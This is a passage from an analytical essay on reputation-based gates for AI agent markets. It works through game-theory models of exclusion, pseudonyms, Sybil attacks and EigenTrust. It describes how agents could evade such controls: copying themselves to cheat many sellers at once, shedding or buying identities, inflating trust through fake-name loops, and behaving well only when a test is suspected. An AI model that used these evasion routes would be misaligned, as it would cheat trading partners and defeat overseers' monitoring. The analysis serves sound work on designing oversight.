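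In Kandori's other result, each agent has a public label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with its conduct. Strangers can then sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if they are patient enough. This is much closer to a gate, because the label lets others punish the specific agent that misbehaved. Like the theorem that Tewolde reports for reputation and three other mechanisms, the result shows that cooperation can be stable, but universal defection can be stable too.

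A label can be as simple as a single number. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave each player a score that rises by one when it helps another player and falls by one when it refuses. Helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b. Each player has a fixed rule for how high a recipient's score must be to get its help, and the rules of players who earn more are copied more often into the next generation. In one simulation, 100 players met in random pairs, about two and a half times each per generation, with c = 0.1 and b = 1. After 166 generations, every player followed the rule of helping anyone whose score was not negative.

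Nowak and Sigmund also derived a condition for a simplified version in which only a player's last decision as a donor counts. Cooperation can be stable only if q > c/b, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, c is what the donor gives up by helping, and b is what the recipient gains. If donors give up a tenth of what recipients gain, they need to know the scores of more than one recipient in ten. If they give up 80 percent, they need to know more than eight in ten. Patience can't make up for weak detection in this model, because a single good deed restores the score and the penalty is always brief. In the exclusion condition, enough patience can make up for any weakness in detection if the ban is permanent.

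A larger market makes this condition harder to meet unless information reaches more agents. When about ten random onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative rules made up an average of 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100. A shared registry would remove this effect if the gatekeepers trusted and consulted it.

Cooperation also tended to undermine itself over longer periods in these simulations. When nearly everyone behaved well, players that helped without checking scores did as well as those that checked, so the number of players that didn't check could grow by chance. Defectors then returned because they could easily exploit these players. Something similar might happen in a market if sellers stopped paying for reputation checks after a few years with little cheating.

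### When a refusal is not a defection

Image scoring has a more basic flaw, which Nowak and Sigmund pointed out themselves. A player that enforces the norm by refusing to help someone with a bad score lowers its own score and ends up looking like a cheat. A selfish player would therefore rather help the cheat.

The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for rules that avoid this. They examined every way of judging a donor as good or bad from its action, its own standing and the recipient's standing, combined with every rule for when to help. Eight of the 4,096 combinations, known as the leading eight, kept cooperation high and resisted invasion by other behaviour. Under all eight, a donor becomes bad if it refuses to help a good recipient and good if it helps one, even if it was bad before. A good donor also stays good under all eight if it refuses to help a bad recipient. The eight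 differ on the remaining cases, such as a good donor that helps a bad recipient.

The port-data payoffs show why the record needs this context. Suppose a record lists what an agent did but not to whom. The agent gains 2 points by cheating an honest partner, so it will deal honestly only if a clean record is worth at least 2 points to it. Defecting against a known cheat that is about to defect gains it only 1 point (1 instead of 0), so it will punish the cheat only if a clean record is worth at most 1 point. These conditions cannot both hold. According to Wolitzky, in dilemmas with this pattern of payoffs, universal defection is then the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which every agent would lose by changing its behaviour alone.

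Also recording what the partner did is enough to solve the problem. A simpler solution is to punish cheats by refusing to trade with them, as a gate does, instead of by cheating them in return. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a partner they expect to be honest, so the record no longer has to distinguish justified punishment from exploitation. This works only if walking away has a higher payoff than a trade in which both sides cheat. That condition is plausible where a refused trade leaves both sides free to find another, but it fails if refusal has a payoff of 0, as in the calculations above. A marketplace can easily lose this advantage by counting declined orders against sellers, which again penalizes them for refusing to trade with cheats.

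### Who carries out the ban

Even if refusing a banned buyer does not damage the seller's record, the seller loses a sale. The buyer may be willing to pay this time, perhaps in advance, and the seller gives up 3 points by turning it away. Each seller would therefore prefer the others to enforce the ban.

In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) proposed solving this by also banning those who don't enforce the ban. In their model, group members choose whether to cooperate and then vote on whom to expel, and one vote is enough. Under the strategy they call Banishment, members expel anyone who cheats, anyone who fails to expel a cheat, anyone who fails to expel that person, and so on. An outcast may return after one round. If players are patient and lose more from a round outside the group than they gain by cheating, nobody benefits from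 departing from the strategy. This holds even when the number of rounds is known, because everyone defects in the final round anyway, so members lose nothing by excluding someone from it.

The model assumes that members see every defection and lose nothing by voting. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen acknowledge that even a small direct loss from punishing would keep members from expelling anyone in the last round, and cooperation would then unravel backward from there. They can restore cooperation by giving members a slight taste for punishing wrongdoers. If enforcing a gate leaves its enforcers worse off, the gate may therefore need a little of the moral motivation it was supposed to replace.

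Sellers who serve banned buyers are also hard to punish. If serving a banned buyer led to permanent exclusion, a seller with d = 0.9 would refuse the 3-point sale only if at least 11 percent of such sales were discovered. Both parties to a secret sale are satisfied, so neither has a reason to report it, as an unpaid seller would. A banned agent could also share its profits with anyone who keeps trading with it. Wolitzky describes Karlan and colleagues' model of informal lending, in which a defaulter pays its other contacts to maintain their relationships. The threat of exclusion then supports only loans small enough that paying these contacts would cost the borrower more than it would gain by defaulting.

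Exclusion can support bad rules as easily as good ones. In an example from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, six players can each earn 100 points a round by acting sensibly or 25 by following a harmful custom. Over two rounds, the threat of expulsion can make them all follow the custom in the first round and finish with 125 points each instead of 200. Competitors may also expel others too readily, because each remaining seller gains when a rival is removed. A reputation registry run by established data sellers might readily exclude a cheat, but it might also exclude a cheaper newcomer.

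### Why victims may keep quiet

All of this depends on someone reporting the defection. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that permanent exclusion can give victims a reason to stay silent. In its example, Ann, Bob and Carol work in pairs at random times, and the third person sees neither the meeting nor what happens in it. Partners choose how much effort to put in. More effort benefits them both, but also makes it more tempting to let the other do the work.

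If each pair relies only on its own future dealings, it can sustain an effort of λ/r, where λ is how often the pair meets and r is how fast the players discount the future. Suppose λ/r is 10. If everyone automatically learned what happened at every meeting, a cheat would lose both partners, and each pair could sustain an effort of 20. If people had to pass the news on themselves and always did so honestly, each pair could sustain about 13, because Ann could cheat Bob and might then meet Carol before Bob could warn her.

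But Bob has no reason to be honest with Carol at that level. Once Ann is excluded for good, Bob has only his relationship with Carol to lose. If he tells Carol about Ann, Carol will understand this and reduce her effort to 10, which makes telling the truth worth 110 points to Bob. If he says nothing, Carol will work at 13 and he can cheat her, which is worth about 188. He will therefore report Ann only if the planned effort is no higher than 10, which the pairs could have managed without any reporting. Ali and Miller prove that the same limit applies to larger groups, so permanent exclusion supports no more cooperation than each pair could sustain on its own.

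The general proof relies on an extreme case in which all of an agent's other partners have cheated it since it last met the current one. Honest reporting must be the agent's best choice even then, which is a demanding standard for a market with thousands of sellers. The assumption that meetings are private may matter more for software agents. If two partners had to register a signed, time-stamped notice before each deal, saying nothing about that deal would look suspicious, and permanent exclusion would work again. But Ali and Miller add that the parties must be able to prove what happened. If they can prove only the time of the deal, the cheat and the victim may both prefer to claim that all went well. Agents could use a payment log to prove that money moved, but not that the port delays in the file were real.

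The order of moves also helps. A later article, *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022), finds that when both sides of a trade are tempted to cheat, honest reporting is possible only at a low volume of trade. When only one side is tempted, reporting does not limit the volume. If the buyer of the port data pays first, only the seller can still cheat, and the buyer has no similar reason to hide the seller's cheating.

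### Convicting the innocent

So far, only guilty agents have lost access. Suppose an agent that cooperates also faces a chance e of conviction in each round, because a payment arrived late or a rival lied. The incentive to cooperate is then weaker, since cooperating lowers the risk of conviction only from p to e. The condition becomes d × (p − e) × (V − W) ≥ T − R, and V also falls because agents that cooperate can expect to lose their access at some point.

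With d = 0.9 and p = 0.1, permanent exclusion stops deterring defection once e exceeds about 1.6 percent. At 1 percent it still deters, but only 37 percent of honest agents would still have access after 100 rounds. Temporary bans harm honest agents less, but false convictions make them less effective too. At an error rate of 1 percent, the shortest ban that deters rises from 13 rounds to 21, and an honest agent is excluded about 17 percent of the time. If every real defection led to a conviction, a one-round ban would still deter, and an honest agent would be excluded only about 1 percent of the time.

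A stricter standard of proof can therefore deter more cheating even if it catches fewer cheats. Permanent exclusion fails when p is 10 percent and e is 2 percent. If gatekeepers demanded better evidence, and p fell to 8 percent and e to 0.2 percent, it would work.

Ali and Miller give a different argument for forgiveness that applies even when nobody makes mistakes. If Ann will eventually return, Bob still has a future with her to protect, so he has less reason to hide what she did and cheat Carol. They prove that temporary exclusion can do strictly better than permanent exclusion in groups of at least four, if the players are patient enough or the group is large enough. In their construction, each offender returns at a separate random time. If all offenders returned at the same time, it would not improve on permanent exclusion, because Bob could cheat too and be forgiven with Ann.

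Ali and Miller also consider making offenders earn their return by working while an innocent partner does nothing. A market could similarly require offenders to pay compensation. With d = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a payment of about 22 points would deter a 2-point defection, and the agent would rather pay it than lose access worth 30 points. Unlike a ban, the payment would not prevent future trade. But if it went to whoever complained, a seller could earn 22 points from a false accusation, compared with 3 from an honest sale.

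## Models of agents that can replace or multiply their identities

An agent that can get a new name for free can escape a ban by dropping its old name and returning as a newcomer. If it cheats, it loses only the difference between how partners treat an established agent and how they treat a stranger. If they treat both equally well, it loses nothing. To deter cheating, a gate that lets agents get new names for free therefore has to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, worse than established agents.

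### What honest newcomers pay

In the port-data trade, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance that cheating leads to exclusion, a ban had to last 13 rounds to deter the buyer. If agents can freely take new names, sellers have to make every unknown buyer wait 13 rounds, because a banned buyer could otherwise return immediately under a new name. An established agent's standing is worth 30 points. An honest newcomer that earns nothing for 13 rounds expects 0.9¹³ × 30, or about 7.6 points, so it loses about 75 percent of that value by waiting.

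Newcomers pay less when the gate catches more cheats, and more when it convicts innocent agents:

| Chance that cheating leads to a ban | Rounds a newcomer must wait | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 53% | 2 | 19% |
| 10% | 13 | 75% |
| 10%, plus a 1% chance of false conviction each round | 21 | 89% |

A gate can also penalize new names in other ways, such as by charging a fee. With any method, the exclusion condition requires that a cheat lose at least (T − R)/(d × p) by replacing a name. That is about 22 points when one defection in ten leads to a ban, and about 2 points when every defection does.

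In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that a large community with free names cannot avoid this kind of loss. In their model, players meet in random pairs and can look up the full history of any name. Each round, a share α of the players leaves and new players replace them. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

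Even when new names are free, full cooperation is possible in theory if everyone stops cooperating for good after anyone defects once. But a single malicious player or mistaken keystroke would then end cooperation for everyone. Under Friedman and Resnick's more robust rule, newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players, who may defect against them in some meetings. The required share of these meetings is about 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)], where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave each round, that is 58 percent, and the average player loses about half a point from a lifetime payoff of ten.

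That loss is much smaller than 75 percent, mainly because every player can see every past defection. A second reason is that established players receive what newcomers lose, whereas nobody benefits from a waiting period.

The proof first shows that established players must earn enough more than newcomers that they would not gain by cheating and starting again under a new identity. It then shows that the most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer payoffs from newcomers to established players. The community could waive these dues after any round without a defection, but if 10,000 players each made a mistake once in a thousand rounds, fewer than one round in 20,000 would be free of defections. Friedman and Resnick show that no other arrangement does noticeably better either.

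Traders on early online sites did impose dues of this sort on newcomers. According to Friedman and Resnick, an eBay seller might ship at once to an established buyer but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear, and people who swapped game cards online expected the newcomer to send first. However, a rule that puts no burden on honest newcomers also fails to burden a cheat who returns under a new identity. For example, if sellers always deliver after payment, making new buyers pay in advance limits how often a cheat can strike but gives it no reason to stop.

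### How a good reputation makes theft more profitable

Once an agent has earned a good reputation, clients trust it with more business, so it can also steal more. Gatta and colleagues modeled this problem by making the volume of business that clients entrust to an agent, v, depend on both the level and the maturity of its reputation. An agent attracts no business if it has a perfect score but no record, or a long record of terrible ratings. Improving the score brings in more business when the record is longer.

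Each round, the agent chooses between honest work and theft. Honest work earns a fee f on each dollar of volume. The agent also decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its ratings later. If it steals, it takes a share θ of the volume, pays a re-entry cost r and starts again with very little reputation. The gate can require a stake equal to a share k of the volume, and a thief forfeits that stake. Honest agents get their stake back, but each staked dollar costs them an amount a per round, because they could have used the money elsewhere.

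If the agent ignores the future and spends nothing on quality, theft pays more at once when

[θ − f − k(1 − a)] × v > r.

Suppose clients entrust the agent with 100 dollars (v = 1). It could steal 80 dollars (θ = 0.8) or earn a 10-dollar fee (f = 0.1). Starting again costs 10 dollars (r = 0.1), and each staked dollar costs 5 cents a round (a = 0.05). Without a stake, a thief ends up with 70 dollars and an honest agent with 10. The stake must reach about 63 dollars (k ≈ 0.63) to make theft no more profitable than honesty. The thief then keeps about 7 dollars after forfeiting the stake and paying to start again. The honest agent also keeps about 7 dollars, because locking up the stake costs it about 3 dollars, nearly a third of its fee.

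Even 63 percent may be too low, because a thief also saves the money it would have spent on quality. The re-entry cost is fixed, so it matters less to bigger agents, and at ten times the volume the stake would have to be about 73 percent. Gatta and colleagues also assume that every thief forfeits its stake. If only half of them did, the stake would have to exceed the entire sum clients had entrusted to the agent.

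However, the one-period test leaves out future income, which can keep an agent honest with a much smaller stake. Gatta and colleagues derive an exact result for the limiting case in which reputations barely change from one round to the next, so a thief that starts again stays near the bottom. Without a stake, each dollar of volume is worth f/(1 − d) to an agent that stays honest forever and θ to an agent that steals once. A better reputation makes the agent less tempted to steal if the fees are worth more than the theft, and more tempted if they are worth less.

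With the same numbers, the fees and the theft are worth the same at a discount factor of 0.875. At 0.9, a dollar of volume is worth a dollar in fees and 80 cents to a thief, so the agent stays honest at every level of reputation, even without a stake. At 0.8, the fees are worth only 50 cents. If a new identity attracts 1 percent of the maximum volume, the agent then stays honest while its volume is below about a third of the maximum but gains more by stealing above that, so a spotless record would be a poor guide to what it will do next. A stake of about 27 percent would deter theft at every level. The full 63 percent is needed only if a thief loses no future income, for instance because it can rebuild its reputation immediately.

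A larger stake can also make theft more tempting for an agent with a large volume. If a staked dollar costs more than 1 − d per round, increasing the stake can reduce the value of staying honest by more than it reduces the proceeds of theft. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, a larger stake never makes an honest agent switch to theft as long as a is smaller than the fee f. They leave open what happens when a stake costs more than the honest fee.

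Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model by computer, with a stealable share of 0.7 and a fee of 0.06. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced the range of reputations at which theft was the best choice. Theft was generally attractive over a wider range when thieves kept their old name and received a bad rating than when they had to start again under a new name, because thieves who kept their name also kept the maturity of their records. A gate that treats theft as one more bad rating can therefore be weaker than one that forces thieves to start again, even if new names are easy to get. When reputations changed faster, the simple rule no longer held, and the temptation could rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others.

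Among agents that always stay honest, a larger stake never improves the quality of their service and may reduce it, because each additional client is worth less to them. Quality also tends to fall as an agent's score rises, because the agent has less left to gain, and it tends to rise as the agent's record matures. These results are theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues chose illustrative parameter values instead of estimating them from a market.

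### One operator with many names

Gatta and colleagues treat ratings as honest reports of quality. But an operator with many names can use them to rate itself, and a network cannot easily tell those names from separate participants. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a central authority, one operator can always pass as many participants except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. For example, if each name had to solve a hard puzzle to prove that a separate computer was behind it, an operator with a thousand times the computing power of the least powerful honest participant could still pass as a thousand participants. If the puzzles arrived at different times, it could reuse the same computers and pass as even more.

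A reputation formula might still be able to ignore the fake names, depending on whether it is symmetric. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* explains that a formula is symmetric if relabelling the participants does not change the scores. Such a formula uses only the pattern of ratings and gives nobody's opinion special weight at the start. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric formula can resist Sybil attacks, except trivial ones that give everyone the same score. An operator could copy the whole network, with a fake participant for each real one and the same ratings among them. A symmetric formula would give each fake the same score as its original, so the best fake would score as high as the best real participant.

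Cheng and Friedman also found reputation formulas that resist fake names. These formulas measure how much trust can flow from a particular participant to others when each rating can carry only a limited amount. Suppose honest participants' ratings of an operator's names can carry 5 units of trust in total. Even if the operator adds a million fake names, no more than 5 units can flow to the operator's names. The drawback is that agents have no universal score, because an agent's reputation depends on which participant is evaluating it.

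EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, produces a single score for everyone by choosing the starting participants in advance. Each participant divides its trust among the others according to how many more good than bad dealings it has had with them. The algorithm then updates every score repeatedly until the scores settle:

new score of i = (1 − g) × (sum over all j of cⱼᵢ × score of j) + g × pᵢ.

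Here cⱼᵢ is the share of j's trust that goes to i, so a rating counts for more if it comes from a participant with a high score. The term pᵢ is positive only for a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and g is the share of trust that returns to them in each update. Fake names that rate only each other get a score of zero, because no trust from the pre-trusted peers reaches them.

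An operator that has already earned some trust can still inflate it. If its agent gives all its trust to one fake name, and that name gives all its trust back, trust that enters the loop keeps circulating. With g = 0.1, this raises the agent's score to 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about five times, what honest ratings alone would give it. EigenTrust also depends on the people who choose the pre-trusted peers. An attacker who controls one of those peers can pass trust to any number of fake names.

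*TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft protocol, uses a similar starting point. Its well-known "seed" identities have a trust score of 1, and any identity that receives no trust from them, directly or through others, has a score of zero. An honest newcomer also starts at zero, so someone the network already trusts has to take the first risk on it. Formulas that resist fake names therefore bring back the distrust of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick found. They also leave open how much access a small score should give. If a gate admitted every identity with a score above zero, an operator with one trusted name could pass a little trust to each of a thousand fakes and get them all admitted.

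### What counts as one agent

In these models, each name has one decision-maker behind it, but an AI agent can copy itself, split into versions with different tasks or run on a new model under the same name. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' AIs. Three months later, the FBI asks why the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.

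Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity links every action of an AI to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with stable goals. Thin identity is enough to hold an operator liable for harm. But they argue that operators will not be able to control their agents perfectly, so the law will also need to penalize AIs directly. That requires thick identity, because a penalty on the wrong AI would not deter the one that misbehaved.

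Copying creates difficulties whether a record covers one copy or all of them. If each copy has its own record, an operator can send one copy to cheat without damaging the others' records. If all copies share a record, they can all cheat in the same round and lose only one name. With a discount factor of 0.9, a data buyer that normally makes one trade per round gains 2 points by cheating one seller, but loses 27 if it is certain to lose its name for good. If it suddenly ran fourteen copies under that name, it could cheat fourteen sellers in the same round and gain 28 points. A human trader could rarely expand that quickly. A gate could limit how many unpaid trades a name may have open at once, but sellers would have to share information about open trades before delivering.

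Changing the model behind a name is harder to handle, because honest operators do it too. If the record carries over to the new model, an operator can earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. If the record resets with each model, honest operators are treated as newcomers every time they upgrade. With a 13-round wait and an upgrade every 50 rounds, an agent would spend about a quarter of its time waiting.

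An operator can also sell an old name, along with the trust others place in it. Such sales are not always harmful. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis, who showed that the chance to sell a name privately can keep its owner honest until the day it leaves, when it would otherwise have no future business to protect. The danger is that a thief may buy the name. In Gatta and colleagues' limiting case, an honest buyer would pay up to f/(1 − d) for each dollar of volume, where f is the fee and d is the discount factor, and a thief would pay up to θ, the share that can be stolen. With a fee of 0.1 and a stealable share of 0.8, the honest buyer can outbid the thief at a discount factor of 0.9, but the thief can outbid the honest buyer at 0.8.

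Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both identity problems with an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the corporation's secure digital certificate. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permission to use that certificate. Because AIs need resources to achieve their goals, Arbel and colleagues expect those that control an A-corp to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Over time, each A-corp would become a unit that has consistent goals and responds to penalties.

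An A-corp could keep one reputation record even as the models and copies inside it changed, because its property would stay at risk. But the prediction that A-corps will develop consistent goals is about AIs that seek resources over long periods, and it may not apply to an agent that exists for a single task. An owner could also close an A-corp with a bad reputation and start another, so a gate would still have to track the owner.

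### Making a second identity expensive

The best arrangement for newcomers would make an agent's first identity easy to get and its second hard to get. Waiting periods and entry fees cannot do this, because they burden an honest newcomer as much as a cheat returning under a new identity.

An advantage of entry fees is that nobody has to judge whether an agent misbehaved. Their main weakness is that the same fee is a larger burden for some participants than for others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a fee must cost a poor player about 111 points to stop a wealthy one from cheating for a 1-point gain, but membership is worth only 10 points, so the poor players would stay out. Similarly, a fee large enough to deter the theft of 10,000 dollars would exclude an agent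 that buys two-dollar files.

A stake can grow with the sums at risk, and an operator can't reduce it by splitting its business among many identities. But somebody has to decide when an agent forfeits the stake, and an honest operator needs capital to enter. With a stake of 63 percent, an operator would have to lock up 6,300 dollars to handle 10,000 dollars of business. A wealthy operator could do this easily, whatever its intentions.

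Binding each identity to a human or firm comes closest to making a second identity hard to get while keeping the first easy to get. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. But certification requires a central authority that gives each participant exactly one identity, and the survey notes that Douceur does not explain how to ensure this. Ensuring it is especially difficult with firms, because one person can own many, so a gate would have to trace firms to their owners, as *httpi* proposes.

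Binding does not have to reveal people's names to those they deal with. Friedman and Resnick describe a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier whose link to your name is hidden even from the authority that issues it. In their analogy, you choose a new identifier, seal it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and sign the outside with your real name. The authority checks that you have not asked before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter inside, which you can show to others as proof that the identifier is your only one. Ordinary encryption can do this electronically. If you use the identifier too soon, though, the authority might guess from the timing that it is yours.

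The remaining loss of privacy depends on how widely each identifier applies. If one identifier covered the whole internet, anyone could connect a person's posts in an alcoholics' support group with their purchases. But if fifty markets each used a separate identifier, the same person could cheat in one and start again with a clean record in each of the others.

People could also borrow or buy identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their real identities. That reluctance has to keep the price of an identity above the minimum that replacing a name must cost. In the port-data trade, this minimum falls from about 22 points to 2 as the chance of a ban rises from one in ten to certainty. Better detection therefore makes identity binding more robust, even if the identity checks do not improve.

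A registry could try to stop the sale of old names by making credentials non-transferable, unlike ERC-8004, which makes identities transferable. However, a seller could still hand over the private key that controls the account, or sell the company that owns it. The registry could require the original owner to prove their presence periodically, but these checks would interrupt agents meant to work unattended. They would also prevent an honest owner from selling a good name on retirement, removing the reason Tadelis found for staying honest until then.

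## Whose benevolence the mechanism assumes

Suppose two agents have each bought a thousand files and paid for every one. One of them cares about the sellers, while the other cares only about keeping its access. The exclusion condition covers only the selfish agent, because it assumes that an agent values nothing but its own payoff. To cover both, let w be the weight that a buyer's agent gives to each point its partner loses. In the port-data trade, an agent that takes the file without paying gains 2 points and costs an honest seller 3. It therefore pays if

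d × p × (V − W) + 3w ≥ 2,

where, as before, d is the discount factor, p is the chance that a defection leads to exclusion, and V − W is what the agent loses by exclusion.

An agent with a w of two-thirds or more pays even if nobody would ever find out, while one with a w of zero pays only if the gate makes it worthwhile. Between those values, the higher an agent's w, the less incentive the gate has to provide. Suppose d is 0.9, access is worth 30 points, and exclusion is permanent and total. A selfish agent then pays only if at least 7.4 percent of defections lead to exclusion. For an agent with a w of one-third, 3.7 percent is enough.

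While both agents pay, nobody can tell them apart. Their behavior toward partners differs only when a defection is likely to go unnoticed or is worth more than all future access. With the numbers above, an agent certain to be excluded would lose 27 points, so the selfish agent would refuse to steal 26 points but would steal 28. An agent that cared about its victim's loss as much as its own gain would refuse both. If the two agents were about to shut down, they would have no future access to lose, so only the selfish one would take the two-dollar file.

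### What it means to trust a gated agent

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that self-interest could be a good enough reason for trust. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he writes that I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. He calls this encapsulated interest. A gate extends the idea to strangers. The buyer's agent has a reason to cooperate with a seller even if it doesn't value that particular relationship, because it values its dealings with all the others who would hear about a defection.

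Critics object that Hardin has described reliability, not trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They don't know this, so he can maintain the relationship while ignoring their interest in not being objectified. He reliably treats them well, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Similarly, an agent that cares only about access might pay a seller promptly, because payment enters the record, but secretly resell the file.

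According to Farrell's *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (2004), Hardin also argues that trust does not apply when I am holding a gun to your head, because I am already certain that you have an overwhelming interest in doing what I say. A gate that caught and punished every defection would make trust irrelevant in the same way.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. By this definition, a seller who relies entirely on the gate does not trust the buyer at all. The paper gives the example of an employee who cooperates with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. It also cites the sociologist Diego Gambetta's warning that coercion may enforce cooperation in specific acts but make treachery more likely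 in others.

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive, and it involves some attachment to that party, like a mentor's to a protégé. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A record of completed trades is mostly evidence of ability. It can also be evidence of integrity, because people judge integrity partly by consistent past actions and third-party reports, though someone can be consistently self-serving. Mayer and colleagues expect evidence of benevolence to emerge only as a relationship develops, which doesn't happen when an agent trades once with each of a thousand strangers.

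Integrity could take the place of benevolence where the gate cannot detect misconduct. An agent that refused to steal on principle would behave well unobserved even if it cared nothing for the seller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar criticism of theories that make goodwill essential to trustworthiness, which is that we can trust strangers to be decent by presuming only that they are committed to common decency. A developer therefore would not have to make an agent benevolent to protect its trading partners from hidden theft, but would have to give it some motive other than network access.

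### What a clean record reveals

In game theory, a player's type is its hidden characteristics, such as whether it enjoys honest dealing. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its type and use to predict its behaviour. If everyone already knows exactly what a player wants and can do, its past conduct may not help them predict what it will do next.

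Their model addresses a puzzle the economist Reinhard Selten posed about a chain store. The store has a monopoly in several towns and faces one potential rival in each. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market, so its only reason to fight is to scare off later rivals. No rivals come after the last town, so the store will share the market there. The second-last rival can work this out, so it knows the store has nothing to gain from fighting it either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so the store never fights and every rival enters.

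A small doubt about the store's type reverses the result. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), a rival that enters gains b if the store shares the market and loses 1 − b if the store fights. Rivals initially assign probability q to the store being a "strong" type, which prefers fighting to sharing. With n towns left, the next rival stays out if q is greater than bⁿ. If b is one-half and q is one in a thousand, the first 91 rivals in a chain of 100 towns stay out. An ordinary store would fight almost any of them that entered, because sharing even once would prove that it was not the strong type.

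The same logic can produce honest dealing. Suppose a seller will make exactly 100 sales, and each buyer has to pay first. A buyer gains as much from real data as it loses from junk, while the seller earns 1 point for real data and 2 for junk. If everyone knew that the seller was selfish, the last buyer would refuse to pay, and by Selten's reasoning so would all the others. But if buyers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the seller is honest by nature, a selfish seller that doesn't discount the future will deliver real data in the first 90 sales. After that, it starts to cheat with some probability. This works even if no seller is benevolent, as long as buyers think that one might be.

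Buyers learn nothing about the seller's motives from those 90 sales, because a selfish seller would have behaved just like one that is honest by nature. The chance that this seller is honest by nature is still one in a thousand. If selfish sellers cheated half the time, ten clean sales would raise that chance to about 50 percent. A record is evidence of an agent's motives only to the extent that an agent with other motives would have behaved differently, so the better a gate works at making selfish agents cooperate, the less buyers can learn about motives from a clean record.

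Hardin (2004) observed that in small communities where everyone can see and punish free-riding, moral commitment and self-interest may both lead a person to cooperate. An observer can't tell which motive would have been enough on its own.

A clean record shows that the agent can do the work, and that it has usually behaved well under the temptations and scrutiny it has faced so far. To learn more about its motives, an overseer could create situations where the agent seems able to get away with cheating. For example, a seller could send a file without asking for payment and see whether the buyer's agent points out the mistake. But an agent that suspected a test would behave well for the same reason it does when its network access depends on its reputation.

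*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that when others can observe a player's conduct only imperfectly, the player cannot permanently maintain a false reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest if everyone knew its type. Suppose buyers are almost certain that a seller is honest by nature. They will blame a bad file on an accident, so the seller can cheat occasionally with little damage to its reputation. But if it cheats often enough, buyers will eventually notice the pattern.

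For example, suppose buyers complain about 10 percent of real files by mistake and 90 percent of junk files. An honest seller would receive about 50 complaints in 500 sales, give or take seven. A seller that sent junk in one sale in twenty would receive about 70. No single complaint would be convincing evidence of cheating, but an honest seller would be unlikely to receive that many.

When the reputation fades, buyers treat the seller as they would have if they had known its type from the start. They don't necessarily stop trading with it. If the exclusion condition holds, the threat of losing future trade can still keep a seller honest even when everyone knows it is selfish. The theorem also concerns the long run, and many agents may not last that long. It assumes that the player's type stays the same, but an operator can replace the model behind a name and make buyers uncertain again.

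### Six premises

Since a clean record reveals so little about motives, a gate has to get good conduct from incentives. The argument that it will do so has six premises:

1. The agent or its operator needs the network.
2. Others notice harm and attribute it to the right identity.
3. Raters report honestly.
4. Gatekeepers serve the common interest.
5. What the network rewards is also good for people outside it.
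6. No agent becomes able to do without the network.

One objection to premise 1 is that a badly trained agent may not care about losing access. *httpi* replies that a fine still leaves the agent with less compute. This reply treats the gate as a way to select agents, not to deter them. If misbehaving agents lost 10 percent of their compute every month and the others kept theirs, the misbehaving ones would have about 8 percent of their original compute after two years, even if none of them changed its behaviour. But this process removes only agents that get caught, so it spares those that hide their misconduct well along with the honest ones.

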